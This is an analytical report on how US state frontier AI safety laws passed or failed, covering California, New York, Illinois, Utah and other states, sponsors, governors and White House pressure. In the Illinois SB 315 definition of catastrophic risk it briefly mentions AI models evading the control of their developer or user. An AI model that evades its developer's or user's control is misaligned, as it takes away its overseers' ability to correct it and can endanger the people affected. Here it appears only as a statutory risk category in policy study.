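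Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025), which provides more direct evidence of legislators' own views of AI. To test whether a sponsor's priorities predict passage, researchers would need to link such survey answers, or the sponsor's earlier work on AI, to whether that sponsor's later bills passed. Comparing sponsors from the same party, chamber and session would hold party control constant. Including their earlier effectiveness scores would help separate priority from general skill, although the published state scores end in 2018 and would need updating.

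There are enough AI bills for such a study. If sponsors who give AI low priority passed 10% of their AI bills and those who give it high priority passed 20%, a simple comparison would need about 200 bills in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. State legislators introduce more AI bills than that in a year.

AI safety bills are much rarer. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), Dean Ball, an official in the Trump administration's science office, said that only a few dozen of the more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 were substantive regulation. Even fewer concern severe harms. In July 2025, *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) identified three state bills that focused on the most advanced models and their particular risks.

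Most state legislation on AI deals with more familiar problems. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) describes 2025 efforts to regulate state agencies' use of AI, protect consumers and children, and preserve existing legal rights.

California's SB 53 is one of the few enacted laws aimed at severe risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two other related laws. Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, that cover catastrophic risk. California's SB 813 creates a state designation for organisations that evaluate AI systems, but does not require developers to use them.

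Most of the data in these studies predate all three laws. Parinandi and colleagues' data end in 2022, and Kim finished the dissertation before California enacted SB 53. Even a complete dataset would contain too few AI safety laws for a regression. If 3 of 30 AI safety bills had passed, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying passage rate would run from about 2% to 27%. Splitting those 30 bills by both party control and sponsor would leave some groups with no laws.

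## Frontier AI safety bills in California, New York and Illinois

AI safety laws are few enough to trace each one from introduction to signature. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier developers. Each state had a Democratic trifecta throughout, and each bill had a committed sponsor, so the three successes alone cannot show whether party or sponsor mattered more. It is more useful to compare these laws with failed bills, and the text each sponsor wanted with the text the governor signed.

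### What the three laws require

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user. The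 definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded almost identically.

The New York and Illinois terms in the table come from those two statutes, and most of the California terms come from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
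|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | yes | no | yes |
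| Annual independent audit | no | no | yes |

Press reports give different figures for Illinois. A Capitol News Illinois story republished by WTOP, a Washington radio station, put the damage threshold at $1 million and the start date at 1 January 2028. The story also said New York requires a one-time audit, but the amended RAISE Act does not. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, matches the statute in listing some Illinois duties as starting in 2027 and others in 2028.

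### California's veto and second attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Democrats had large majorities in both chambers in both years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second. Wiener's skill and commitment, his party's majorities and the identity of the governor may all have been necessary for SB 53 to become law, but they were the same for both bills, so they cannot explain why SB 1047 failed.

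SB 1047 was the more demanding bill. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Legislative leaders did not block it. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee released it from the Suspense File in August 2024, after removing a provision that would have created a new state agency.

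Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), another law firm's summary, attributes the veto to concern that the bill could stifle innovation. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 did not address this objection, since it uses the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. Either Newsom changed his mind about regulating by size, or that objection mattered less to him than the others.

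When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to recommend rules for frontier AI. They published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener used it to develop SB 53. MultiState notes that the bill leaves out the third-party audits the report recommended. The report probably helped SB 53 in part because Newsom had set up the group, so he could sign a bill based on its work without seeming to reverse his veto.

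In a June 2025 press release published by the New York State Senate, Senator Andrew Gounardes linked to the California report to support his frontier AI bill. New York's governor, who had not commissioned the report, still demanded a rewrite of the bill six months later. An expert report may have more influence on the governor who commissioned it, although the California and New York bills also differed in content.

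The narrower content of SB 53 is a more direct explanation for its success. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied them, and that it lost provisions on safety and liability. City & State New York (2025) also describes significant changes that AI developers had asked for.

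The companies' positions changed along with the text. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic gave it only lukewarm support after asking for amendments, but endorsed SB 53 before the final votes. It is impossible to tell from these two bills whether Newsom responded to the companies or to the milder text, because the milder text also made some companies more favourable.

The national debate had also changed by mid-2025, when Congress considered a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation and then dropped it. This may have made a state law seem more urgent to Newsom, and it gave companies a reason to accept a mild state law that could serve as a model for a federal one.

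Wiener's main contribution in 2025 was probably to return so soon with a bill the governor could accept. Many sponsors would have dropped the issue after a veto, or reintroduced the same text and lost again. Another Democrat might have turned the governor's expert report into a bill, but the governor would probably not have commissioned it without SB 1047. If so, the failed bill was one of the more important causes of the later law, and Wiener would get no credit for it in a count of enacted bills.

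### The RAISE Act in New York

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in New York, and Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work for the data company Palantir. Morgan Lewis reports that California's failed SB 1047 inspired the bill.

Bores wrote in a memo that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. According to MultiState, legislators removed the third-party audits and whistleblower protections before the bill passed. Bores's office explained that New York's labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

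The version that both chambers passed on 12 June 2025 was still stricter than SB 53. It banned developers from releasing a model if they had determined it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one.

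New York's rules allowed a long delay before the RAISE Act reached the governor. The state constitution sets a deadline for the governor to act on a bill, but not for the legislature to send it. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* explains that because the Senate had passed the RAISE Act first, its sponsor could ask for the bill to be held. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, report that it reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, which gave Hochul a ready-made alternative.

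New York governors can also make their signature conditional on "chapter amendments". The governor agrees on changes with the sponsor and legislative leaders, signs the original bill, and relies on the legislature to pass the changes in a separate bill the following year. In early December, Hochul sent back a version of the RAISE Act with the text crossed out and replaced. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites people who had seen the new text and described it as a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers rejected the changes.

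Ten days of negotiation followed, according to The American Prospect, which also reported the penalties in Hochul's proposal. The other terms in the table's middle column are SB 53's, on the assumption that Hochul copied them.

| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
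| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | yes | no | no |
| Developers pay for a state oversight office | no | no | yes |

Hochul got the basic structure she wanted. The sponsors kept the shorter reporting deadline and a higher penalty for repeated violations. The final law created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting rules later. The difference between the last two columns roughly measures what the legislators gained by bargaining. It may overstate their gains, because Hochul may have opened with less than she was willing to accept, and the new office may have been her idea.

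Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed and replaced the entire original text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that most of the changes brought the law into line with California's.

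The companies had pressed for this. The American Prospect reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. The timing does not prove that the fundraisers influenced her, since she could have wanted a common standard with California anyway. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

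The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), presented the RAISE Act as a victory over millions of dollars of lobbying. The industry failed to stop the law but got most of what it wanted in the text. An anonymous source in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* complained that California's SB 53, which its supporters had intended as a minimum, would become the maximum.

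The RAISE Act counts as a complete success in a study that records only whether a bill became law, and an effectiveness score would give Bores or Gounardes full credit for it. Comparing the final text with the original would make it closer to a partial success. The choice of measure could therefore lead to different conclusions about how much a sponsor matters.

### The governor as a separate gate

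In both states the governor belonged to the same party as the legislative majority. This removes the partisan motive for a veto, but the governor may still disagree with the legislature about policy, hear from different companies, or be considering a national audience. An override is rarely a realistic threat, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto since about 1980. In 2023 Hochul vetoed a contested business regulation, a ban on non-compete agreements, after both chambers passed it.

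The scale from 0 (no legal duties) to 10 (the strictest regime) shows why New York's procedure produced a different result from California's. Suppose there is no law, the legislature wants one at 7, and the governor most wants one at 3 but prefers any law between 0 and 6 to no law.

In California, legislators choose the final text of a bill and the governor can only accept or reject it. If they know the governor's position, they can pass a bill that goes almost as far as the governor will accept, but if they misjudge it and go too far, they get nothing. SB 1047 looks like such a misjudgement, and Wiener learned more from the veto about what Newsom would accept.

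A New York governor can answer the bill at 7 by offering to sign a law at 3. Legislators who prefer 3 to nothing have a reason to agree, though they can bargain for more if they think she also wants a law. This procedure makes it less likely that the bill fails completely, but it gives the governor much of the drafting power. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits what happened in California and New York. California got no law from SB 1047 in 2024, while New York got a law closer to the governor's first offer than to the sponsors' bill.

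A sponsor's skill at negotiating with the governor therefore matters as much as skill at winning votes. Someone trying to change who holds power could gain more from winning the governorship than from adding a few seats to a party's already large legislative majority.

### Illinois and SB 315

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 without a public fight over its content. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*, the bill began in January 2025 as a set of technical changes to a law on predatory loans. Illinois legislators use such "shell bills" to hold a place for a proposal they have not yet written.

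Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, announced the AI version of SB 315 on 13 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records that an amendment then replaced the bill's entire text and that the Senate passed it on 21 May. The bill passed the legislature on 29 May, 16 days after the announcement. A bill can hardly move that fast unless leaders give it a hearing and floor time, so this is a clear case of positive agenda control. A prediction model using the text as introduced would have classified SB 315 as a lending bill.

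The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). WTOP reports that the five opponents were Republicans and that the House vote was unanimous. *Illinois SB 315 Heads to Governor*, a compliance newsletter from Tech Jacks Solutions, gives the House count as 110–0.

Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats in the Illinois Senate and 78 of the 118 in the House. At least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives must have voted for the bill, even if every Democrat did. But Democrats could have passed it alone, since it needed only 30 votes in the Senate and 60 in the House.

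Republicans influenced the bill's text. The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee on 13 May that nothing in the bill would prevent "my next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. The final law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Fixing the weakness Curran identified arguably made the law stronger.

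Senate Republicans asked for changes. According to Schweikert, so did the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, and Secure AI, a nonprofit that advocates AI regulation. Their amendments specified what an audit must include, protected companies' confidential information, added disclosure statements and fees, and postponed the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. The Daily Herald reports that another amendment made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act. These reports do not specify which group requested each change, so it is unclear how much of the delay Republicans were responsible for.

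Edly-Allen also amended the bill herself on the day of the Senate vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted a passage on which company was responsible when someone modified another developer's model. Startups had complained that companies building on existing models might fall under the law. Such companies still might after the deletion, because the definition of a frontier model counts computing used for later modifications as well as the original training.

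Illinois's audit requirement went beyond what California and New York required, and some companies opposed it. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI startups, argued that audits would be expensive and would depart from the idea of a shared framework for the three states. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors had no established standards to apply. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that he and his colleagues kept the requirement because specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work.

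The sponsors' decision to keep the audits is the best evidence from Illinois that they affected the outcome, because they could have dropped the audits and still passed a law like California's. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits, helped the bill. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee in April that the company preferred federal rules but was open to states adopting coordinated ones in the absence of a federal law.

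It is less clear that the sponsors' technical expertise mattered. Secure AI's policy director, Scott Wisor, helped shape the bill, and legislators could copy most of the definitions from California and New York. A legislator with no technical training can sponsor a frontier AI bill if experienced outsiders write much of it. Expertise probably mattered more in 2024 and early 2025, when legislators had no enacted text to copy.

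### Whether another member would have carried the bill

Illinois had an alternative frontier bill, which makes it easier to imagine what would have happened without Edly-Allen and Didech. In February 2026, Democratic senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

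By contrast, SB 315 preserves existing legal duties and remedies and adds new duties for developers. Both bills' sponsors belonged to the majority party, so party control does not explain which approach became law. Without SB 315, Illinois might still have passed a frontier AI bill in 2026, but possibly one that reduced developers' liability.

Didech had also tried before, in 2025, with HB 3506, which included safety protocols and annual outside audits but did not pass that year. As in California, the sponsor and the majority party were the same when the later bill succeeded. By 2026, however, two other large states had passed similar laws, major developers supported the approach, and a committed senator was leading the bill in the other chamber.

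New York's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, may have influenced Illinois more than they influenced their own state. Illinois's SB 315 includes the 72-hour reporting deadline, the $3 million penalty for repeated violations and the developer disclosure statements from the final RAISE Act, none of which are in California's SB 53. Bores and Gounardes gained these provisions in December 2025, and Illinois wrote them into its own law seven months later, although that law does not take effect until 2027. If New York had simply copied California's law, Illinois might well have done the same.

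How much an additional champion matters in any of these states depends on who else was available to champion a bill. In California, legislators besides Wiener were interested in the subject. In September 2026, the state enacted SB 813, which Democratic Senator Jerry McNerney had introduced, and AB 1405, from Democratic Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

SB 813 created a state designation for organisations that evaluate AI systems, which must show expertise, independence and documented methods to earn it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains that organisations wanting this designation must obtain it by 2028, and that AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois requires audits but has no comparable system for approving auditors.

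These bills suggest that sponsors for moderate AI oversight are not especially scarce in California. They are weaker evidence that someone else would have carried SB 1047, which came earlier and faced much stronger opposition. The first sponsor of a contested proposal is harder to replace than the sponsor of a related bill introduced after the first law has passed.

### Democratic trifectas without a frontier law

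A list of only enacted laws makes legislator priority and party control look like better predictors than they are. Suppose that legislators in Democratic trifectas introduced 15 frontier bills, 12 of them with a champion, and that three of those 12 became law. Every law would have had a champion and a Democratic trifecta, but three quarters of the bills with champions would still have failed.

The number of failed bills is uncertain, because they attract little attention and legislators often replace a bill's content or reintroduce it under a new number. But several show that a Democratic trifecta and a willing sponsor are not enough for a bill to become law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Didech's HB 3506 did not pass the Illinois legislature in 2025. In Massachusetts, Senator Barry Finegold introduced a bill in 2025 with duties similar to those in SB 1047, but it had not become law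 by the time Illinois passed SB 315.

Democrats held trifectas in 16 states in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine counts Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to put comprehensive safety duties on frontier developers, so 13 of the 16 had not done so by July 2026.

Connecticut and Virginia chose lighter measures that do not impose duties like those in SB 53 on frontier developers. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the state choose up to five expert organisations for a pilot programme to assess AI systems. Virginia's HB 797, passed in April 2026, allows a state commission to study whether such organisations would be useful.

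Party control still seems to matter. Three states picked at random would all have Democratic trifectas about 3% of the time. But that calculation treats the three decisions as independent, and New York and Illinois both borrowed from California, so the three laws are weaker evidence than three separate decisions would be.

Population distinguishes the trifectas that enacted laws from the others better than party does. California, New York and Illinois are the three most populous of the 16 trifectas. Large states have more professional legislatures, with more staff to write technical bills, and their markets are harder for developers to ignore. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market. Legislators in small states have less reason to spend time on a fourth law, which might add little because the same companies already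 have to comply with the first three.

A large population alone is not enough either. Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, the other three of the six most populous states, did not have Democratic trifectas, and by Davis Wright Tremaine's count none had passed a comparable law. Six states are too few to separate the effect of party from that of other differences between them, such as the strength of the local technology industry or the presence of a champion. A better test would be to collect every frontier bill introduced in the 16 Democratic trifectas, record how far each got and who sponsored it, and compare champions' bills with other sponsors' bills in the same state.

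## When AI bills divide the parties in the states

Democratic trifectas passed all three frontier laws, but Republican state legislators have sponsored similar bills. Several of those bills failed or were narrowed in 2026 after opposition from other Republicans, including White House officials. A bill can therefore fail under a Republican majority because most Republican members dislike it or because a few leaders refuse to let them vote on it.

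### What legislators wanted in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators an online survey about AI. The emails followed up an earlier study of legislators, which Schiff and Schiff published in 2023. Only 129 legislative offices took part, a response rate of about 2%, but they came from 44 states. The table shows the percentage of each party's respondents who gave each answer.

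| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
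| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Of all respondents, 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate it. A small majority of Republicans (53%) preferred less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of building the government's own expertise in AI.

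Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as advisers on AI policy. But both parties ranked academic researchers and think tanks second out of seven groups for advice on AI's ethical and social effects.

About 45% of respondents would support a law requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, again with no significant gap between the parties. This is the result closest to an AI safety bill. Together with the answers on government expertise, it suggests that a bill making companies publish safety plans would lose fewer Republican votes than one that also created a state office to supervise them.

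The sample is too small to show that the parties agreed. It included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap of less than roughly 17 points between them could plausibly be due to chance. The gaps on formal regulation, police use and autonomous weapons are larger, but the survey could easily miss a real difference of 10 points on privacy. Legislators who answered a survey about AI are also probably more interested in the subject than the 98% who did not, so the results may overstate legislators' support for regulation. None of the respondents came from California or Texas.

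### Four triggers of party conflict

Jacobson and colleagues studied how legislators handled AI bills that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, using votes, hearings and floor speeches from 2019 to 2022. They describe four things that can divide the parties. The first is the definition of the problem, since legislators tend to follow their party once a sponsor links AI to an issue such as racial justice. The second is the policy tool, because Republicans resist tools that enlarge government. The third is who testifies, particularly when industry and civil rights groups take opposing sides. The fourth is the policy area, which may already be partisan.

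AI touches so many subjects that a bill's sponsor can often choose its policy area. Sponsors can attach a bill to the area where it will meet the least resistance, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping."

Idaho's HB 118 concerned software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, at first wanted to require proof that such software was free of bias. Another representative denied that it was racially biased, and the bill narrowly passed out of committee. Chaney then dropped the requirement and argued for transparency alone. The amended bill, which opened the software's documents to public inspection with no exception for trade secrets, passed the Republican-dominated legislature unanimously.

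The bill also had well-organised support from bail insurance companies, which lose business when courts release defendants without bail. The head of their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft and amend the bill. Republicans who listen to industry will therefore sometimes support regulation if an established industry sees AI as a threat.

In Illinois, a 2019 bill required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. The amendment created no new enforcement powers, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

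Colorado's parties split completely over a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for large exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes. Six academics backed it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

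These comparisons do not isolate the effect of framing. Chaney gave up a substantive requirement as well as an argument, so his experience shows the value of compromise at least as much as that of better framing. Colorado's two bills affected different people, and insurers were far better organised than the makers of facial recognition software. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may vote for notice and consent as a first step, while Republicans vote for the same text to prevent stronger rules.

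All of the bills became law, including the one that passed on party lines, because Democrats held Colorado's legislature and did not need Republican votes. A sponsor in the majority can pass a partisan bill if the rest of the party supports it. The triggers are more dangerous to a bill whose sponsor's own party is divided, but a study of enacted laws can't show how many such bills failed.

### Doug Fiefia's frontier bill in Utah

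In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, introduced HB 286, which resembled California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its main terms. The bill had essentially the same computing and revenue thresholds as the three frontier laws. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, as in California, report safety incidents within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan for large chatbots that minors were likely to use, and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

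Fiefia fits the description of a champion. He used to manage a team at Google that helped companies use an early AI model. He told Republican activists that AI would be "our biggest fight", according to WTOP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), and he co-chairs a national task force on AI policy with a Vermont Democrat. In his first year he also got a bill enacted, the Utah Digital Choice Act, which requires social media services to let users move their data to a rival.

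The table combines the Utah House of Representatives (2026) committee report, the bill history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), and Axios' February article *Scoop* (2026), which describes the White House's role.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | A House committee recommends a revised bill, 8–0, with two members absent |
| Around 1 February | White House officials start urging Fiefia to drop the bill |
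| 5 February | The House "circles" the bill, setting it aside without a final vote |
| 12 February | The White House sends a memo to the Senate majority leader |
| 3 March | The House returns the bill to its Rules Committee |
| 6 March | The session ends and the bill dies |

In a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs declared "categorical" opposition to the bill and called it "unfixable", without giving a legal reason or asking for a change. A source told Axios that a White House official had said Fiefia could do nothing to satisfy him.

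UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo a few days before the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to circle the bill, but the bill history shows that the bill was circled a week before the memo. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate, but the history shows no House vote sending it there.

If the dated history is right, the memo cannot have caused the House to set the bill aside. The private conversations might have, since they apparently began a few days earlier, though Axios reports talks with Fiefia but not with Snider. The memo probably did more to stop the bill from coming back, because the House still had about three weeks to take it up again. House Speaker Mike Schultz said lawmakers would keep studying the bill and that he understood the administration's concerns. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for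 the bill, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", as quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

Some Utah Republicans also had their own objections. Senator Dan McCay told WTOP that the bill went well beyond child safety and would have driven AI companies out of the state. The unanimous committee vote suggests broad support, but nobody knows how the full House would have voted. Setting the bill aside spared members a public choice between the White House and the parents' groups that wanted it.

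A second bill from Fiefia shows that a leader's support was not enough either. HB 438 would have set safety rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or romance with the user. According to the Better Utah Institute, it passed the House 68–1 on 20 February. Its Senate floor sponsor was Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader who had received the White House memo about HB 286. The Senate rejected it 12–15 on 5 March, with two members absent.

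The majority's leaders let HB 438 reach the floor, where one of them was responsible for it, so agenda control does not explain its defeat. Most voting senators opposed the bill, or at least opposed passing it that week. HB 286 failed in the same session, under the same majority and with the same first sponsor, but it never got a final vote.

Utah's Republicans supported some AI legislation. In 2024 they passed the country's first law aimed specifically at generative AI, which requires companies to disclose when people are dealing with it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that legislators ended the 2026 session without passing any of several bills to regulate AI. But LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) records that the governor signed an AI bill with two Republican sponsors, HB 276, on 24 March.

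Fiefia then ran against McCay for the state Senate and won the Republican primary on 23 June with 69.5% of the vote. He had made AI central to his campaign and attacked the industry's political spending. In the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), McCay attributed the result to the cost of petrol, food and housing, and noted that many other incumbents had also lost. Fiefia's win shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary in this district, but not that AI was the reason he won.

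Fiefia's move to the Senate barely changes the vote count there. If McCay was one of the 15 senators who opposed the chatbot bill, and Fiefia had held McCay's seat, the bill would have lost 13–14 instead of 12–15. Fiefia could add more votes by persuading other senators. But he has left the House, where the frontier bill stalled, so a new version of that bill would need a committed partner there.

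### White House pressure in other Republican states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states could also lose federal money for high-speed internet. The order did not itself override any state law, and it exempted child safety protections, according to Deseret News (2026).

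White House officials also contacted legislators before their bills could become law. PYMNTS, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the officials lobbied legislators or governors in Florida, Utah, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. All six states had Republican majorities.

Tennessee has the clearest record of the White House's influence on a state AI bill. Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, had combined rules for chatbots with rules for large frontier models in SB 2171. On 24 March 2026 he told a committee that the bill was dear to his heart because it protected children, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the frontier rules. He had received a phone call that morning, and he told the committee, "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House,"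 according to Axios' *Scoop* (April 2026).

Nebraska's LB 1083, from Republican senator Tanya Storer, began as another transparency bill modelled on laws in states such as California and New York. White House officials asked for changes there too, and an amendment narrowed the bill to chatbots.

Yager and Storer had both tried a version of subsystem shopping by tying their AI bills to child protection, a comfortable subject for Republicans that the executive order exempted. The approach worked for the chatbot rules but failed for the frontier rules, because White House officials examined the bills' requirements for developers and objected to them.

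In Missouri, a Republican bill would have made the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it caused. The sponsor told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, about a call with the White House on softening the bill. MultiState reports that legislators also worried about losing $900 million in federal broadband money. WTOP reports that bills in Missouri and Louisiana stalled because of the administration's resistance, and Pluribus News' *White House ramps up pressure on states eyeing AI regulations* adds that Louisiana legislators shelved several bills at once.

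It is hard to estimate how many of these bills would otherwise have passed. Most bills fail anyway, and a sponsor whose bill is in trouble may prefer to blame Washington. Reporters also hear more about attempts that changed something than about calls that legislators ignored. The evidence in Yager's case is stronger than in most because he had defended the frontier provisions two weeks earlier, then named the White House as the reason for removing them.

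In March, 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing their colleagues to abandon bills on the leading AI companies. Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that by June, legislators from both parties were regulating AI despite the president's warning.

### Florida's governor, Senate and House

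Republicans held Florida's governorship and both legislative chambers in 2026. Governor Ron DeSantis made an "AI Bill of Rights" one of his priorities, and Senator Tom Leek sponsored it as SB 482. It was a consumer protection bill, not an AI safety bill in the narrow sense. According to WLRN's *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026), it would have required minors to get a parent's consent to use companion chatbots, and chatbots to remind users they were not human. Companies that broke the rules and failed to correct the problem within 45 days could have faced fines of $50,000.

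The Senate passed the bill on 4 March, according to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The House did not act on it. The House version, HB 1395, had to go through four committees, which WLRN's *DeSantis and Florida's House Differ on AI Legislation* (2026) describes as a traditional sign that leaders oppose a bill. HB 1395 was still in committee after almost two months.

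DeSantis put the bill on the agenda of a special session in April. On the first day, House Speaker Daniel Perez announced that the House would not consider it because no member had filed a bill on the subject. The Senate passed its version anyway, by 37 to 1, according to CBS News' *Florida House again rejects Gov. Ron DeSantis' AI, vaccine measures*. The only opponent, Republican senator Erin Grall, thought it was too weak, partly because it did not let people sue. BillSponsor's *Florida Senate Bill 2* (2026) records that the bill failed in the House the next day.

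Perez argued that AI was a matter of national security, that the president had issued an order on it, and that the federal government should set the rules. In Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026), he linked the House's position to the White House's, and administration officials had contacted him to discourage the bill. But the order did not require Florida to wait, and it exempted child safety, the subject of much of the bill.

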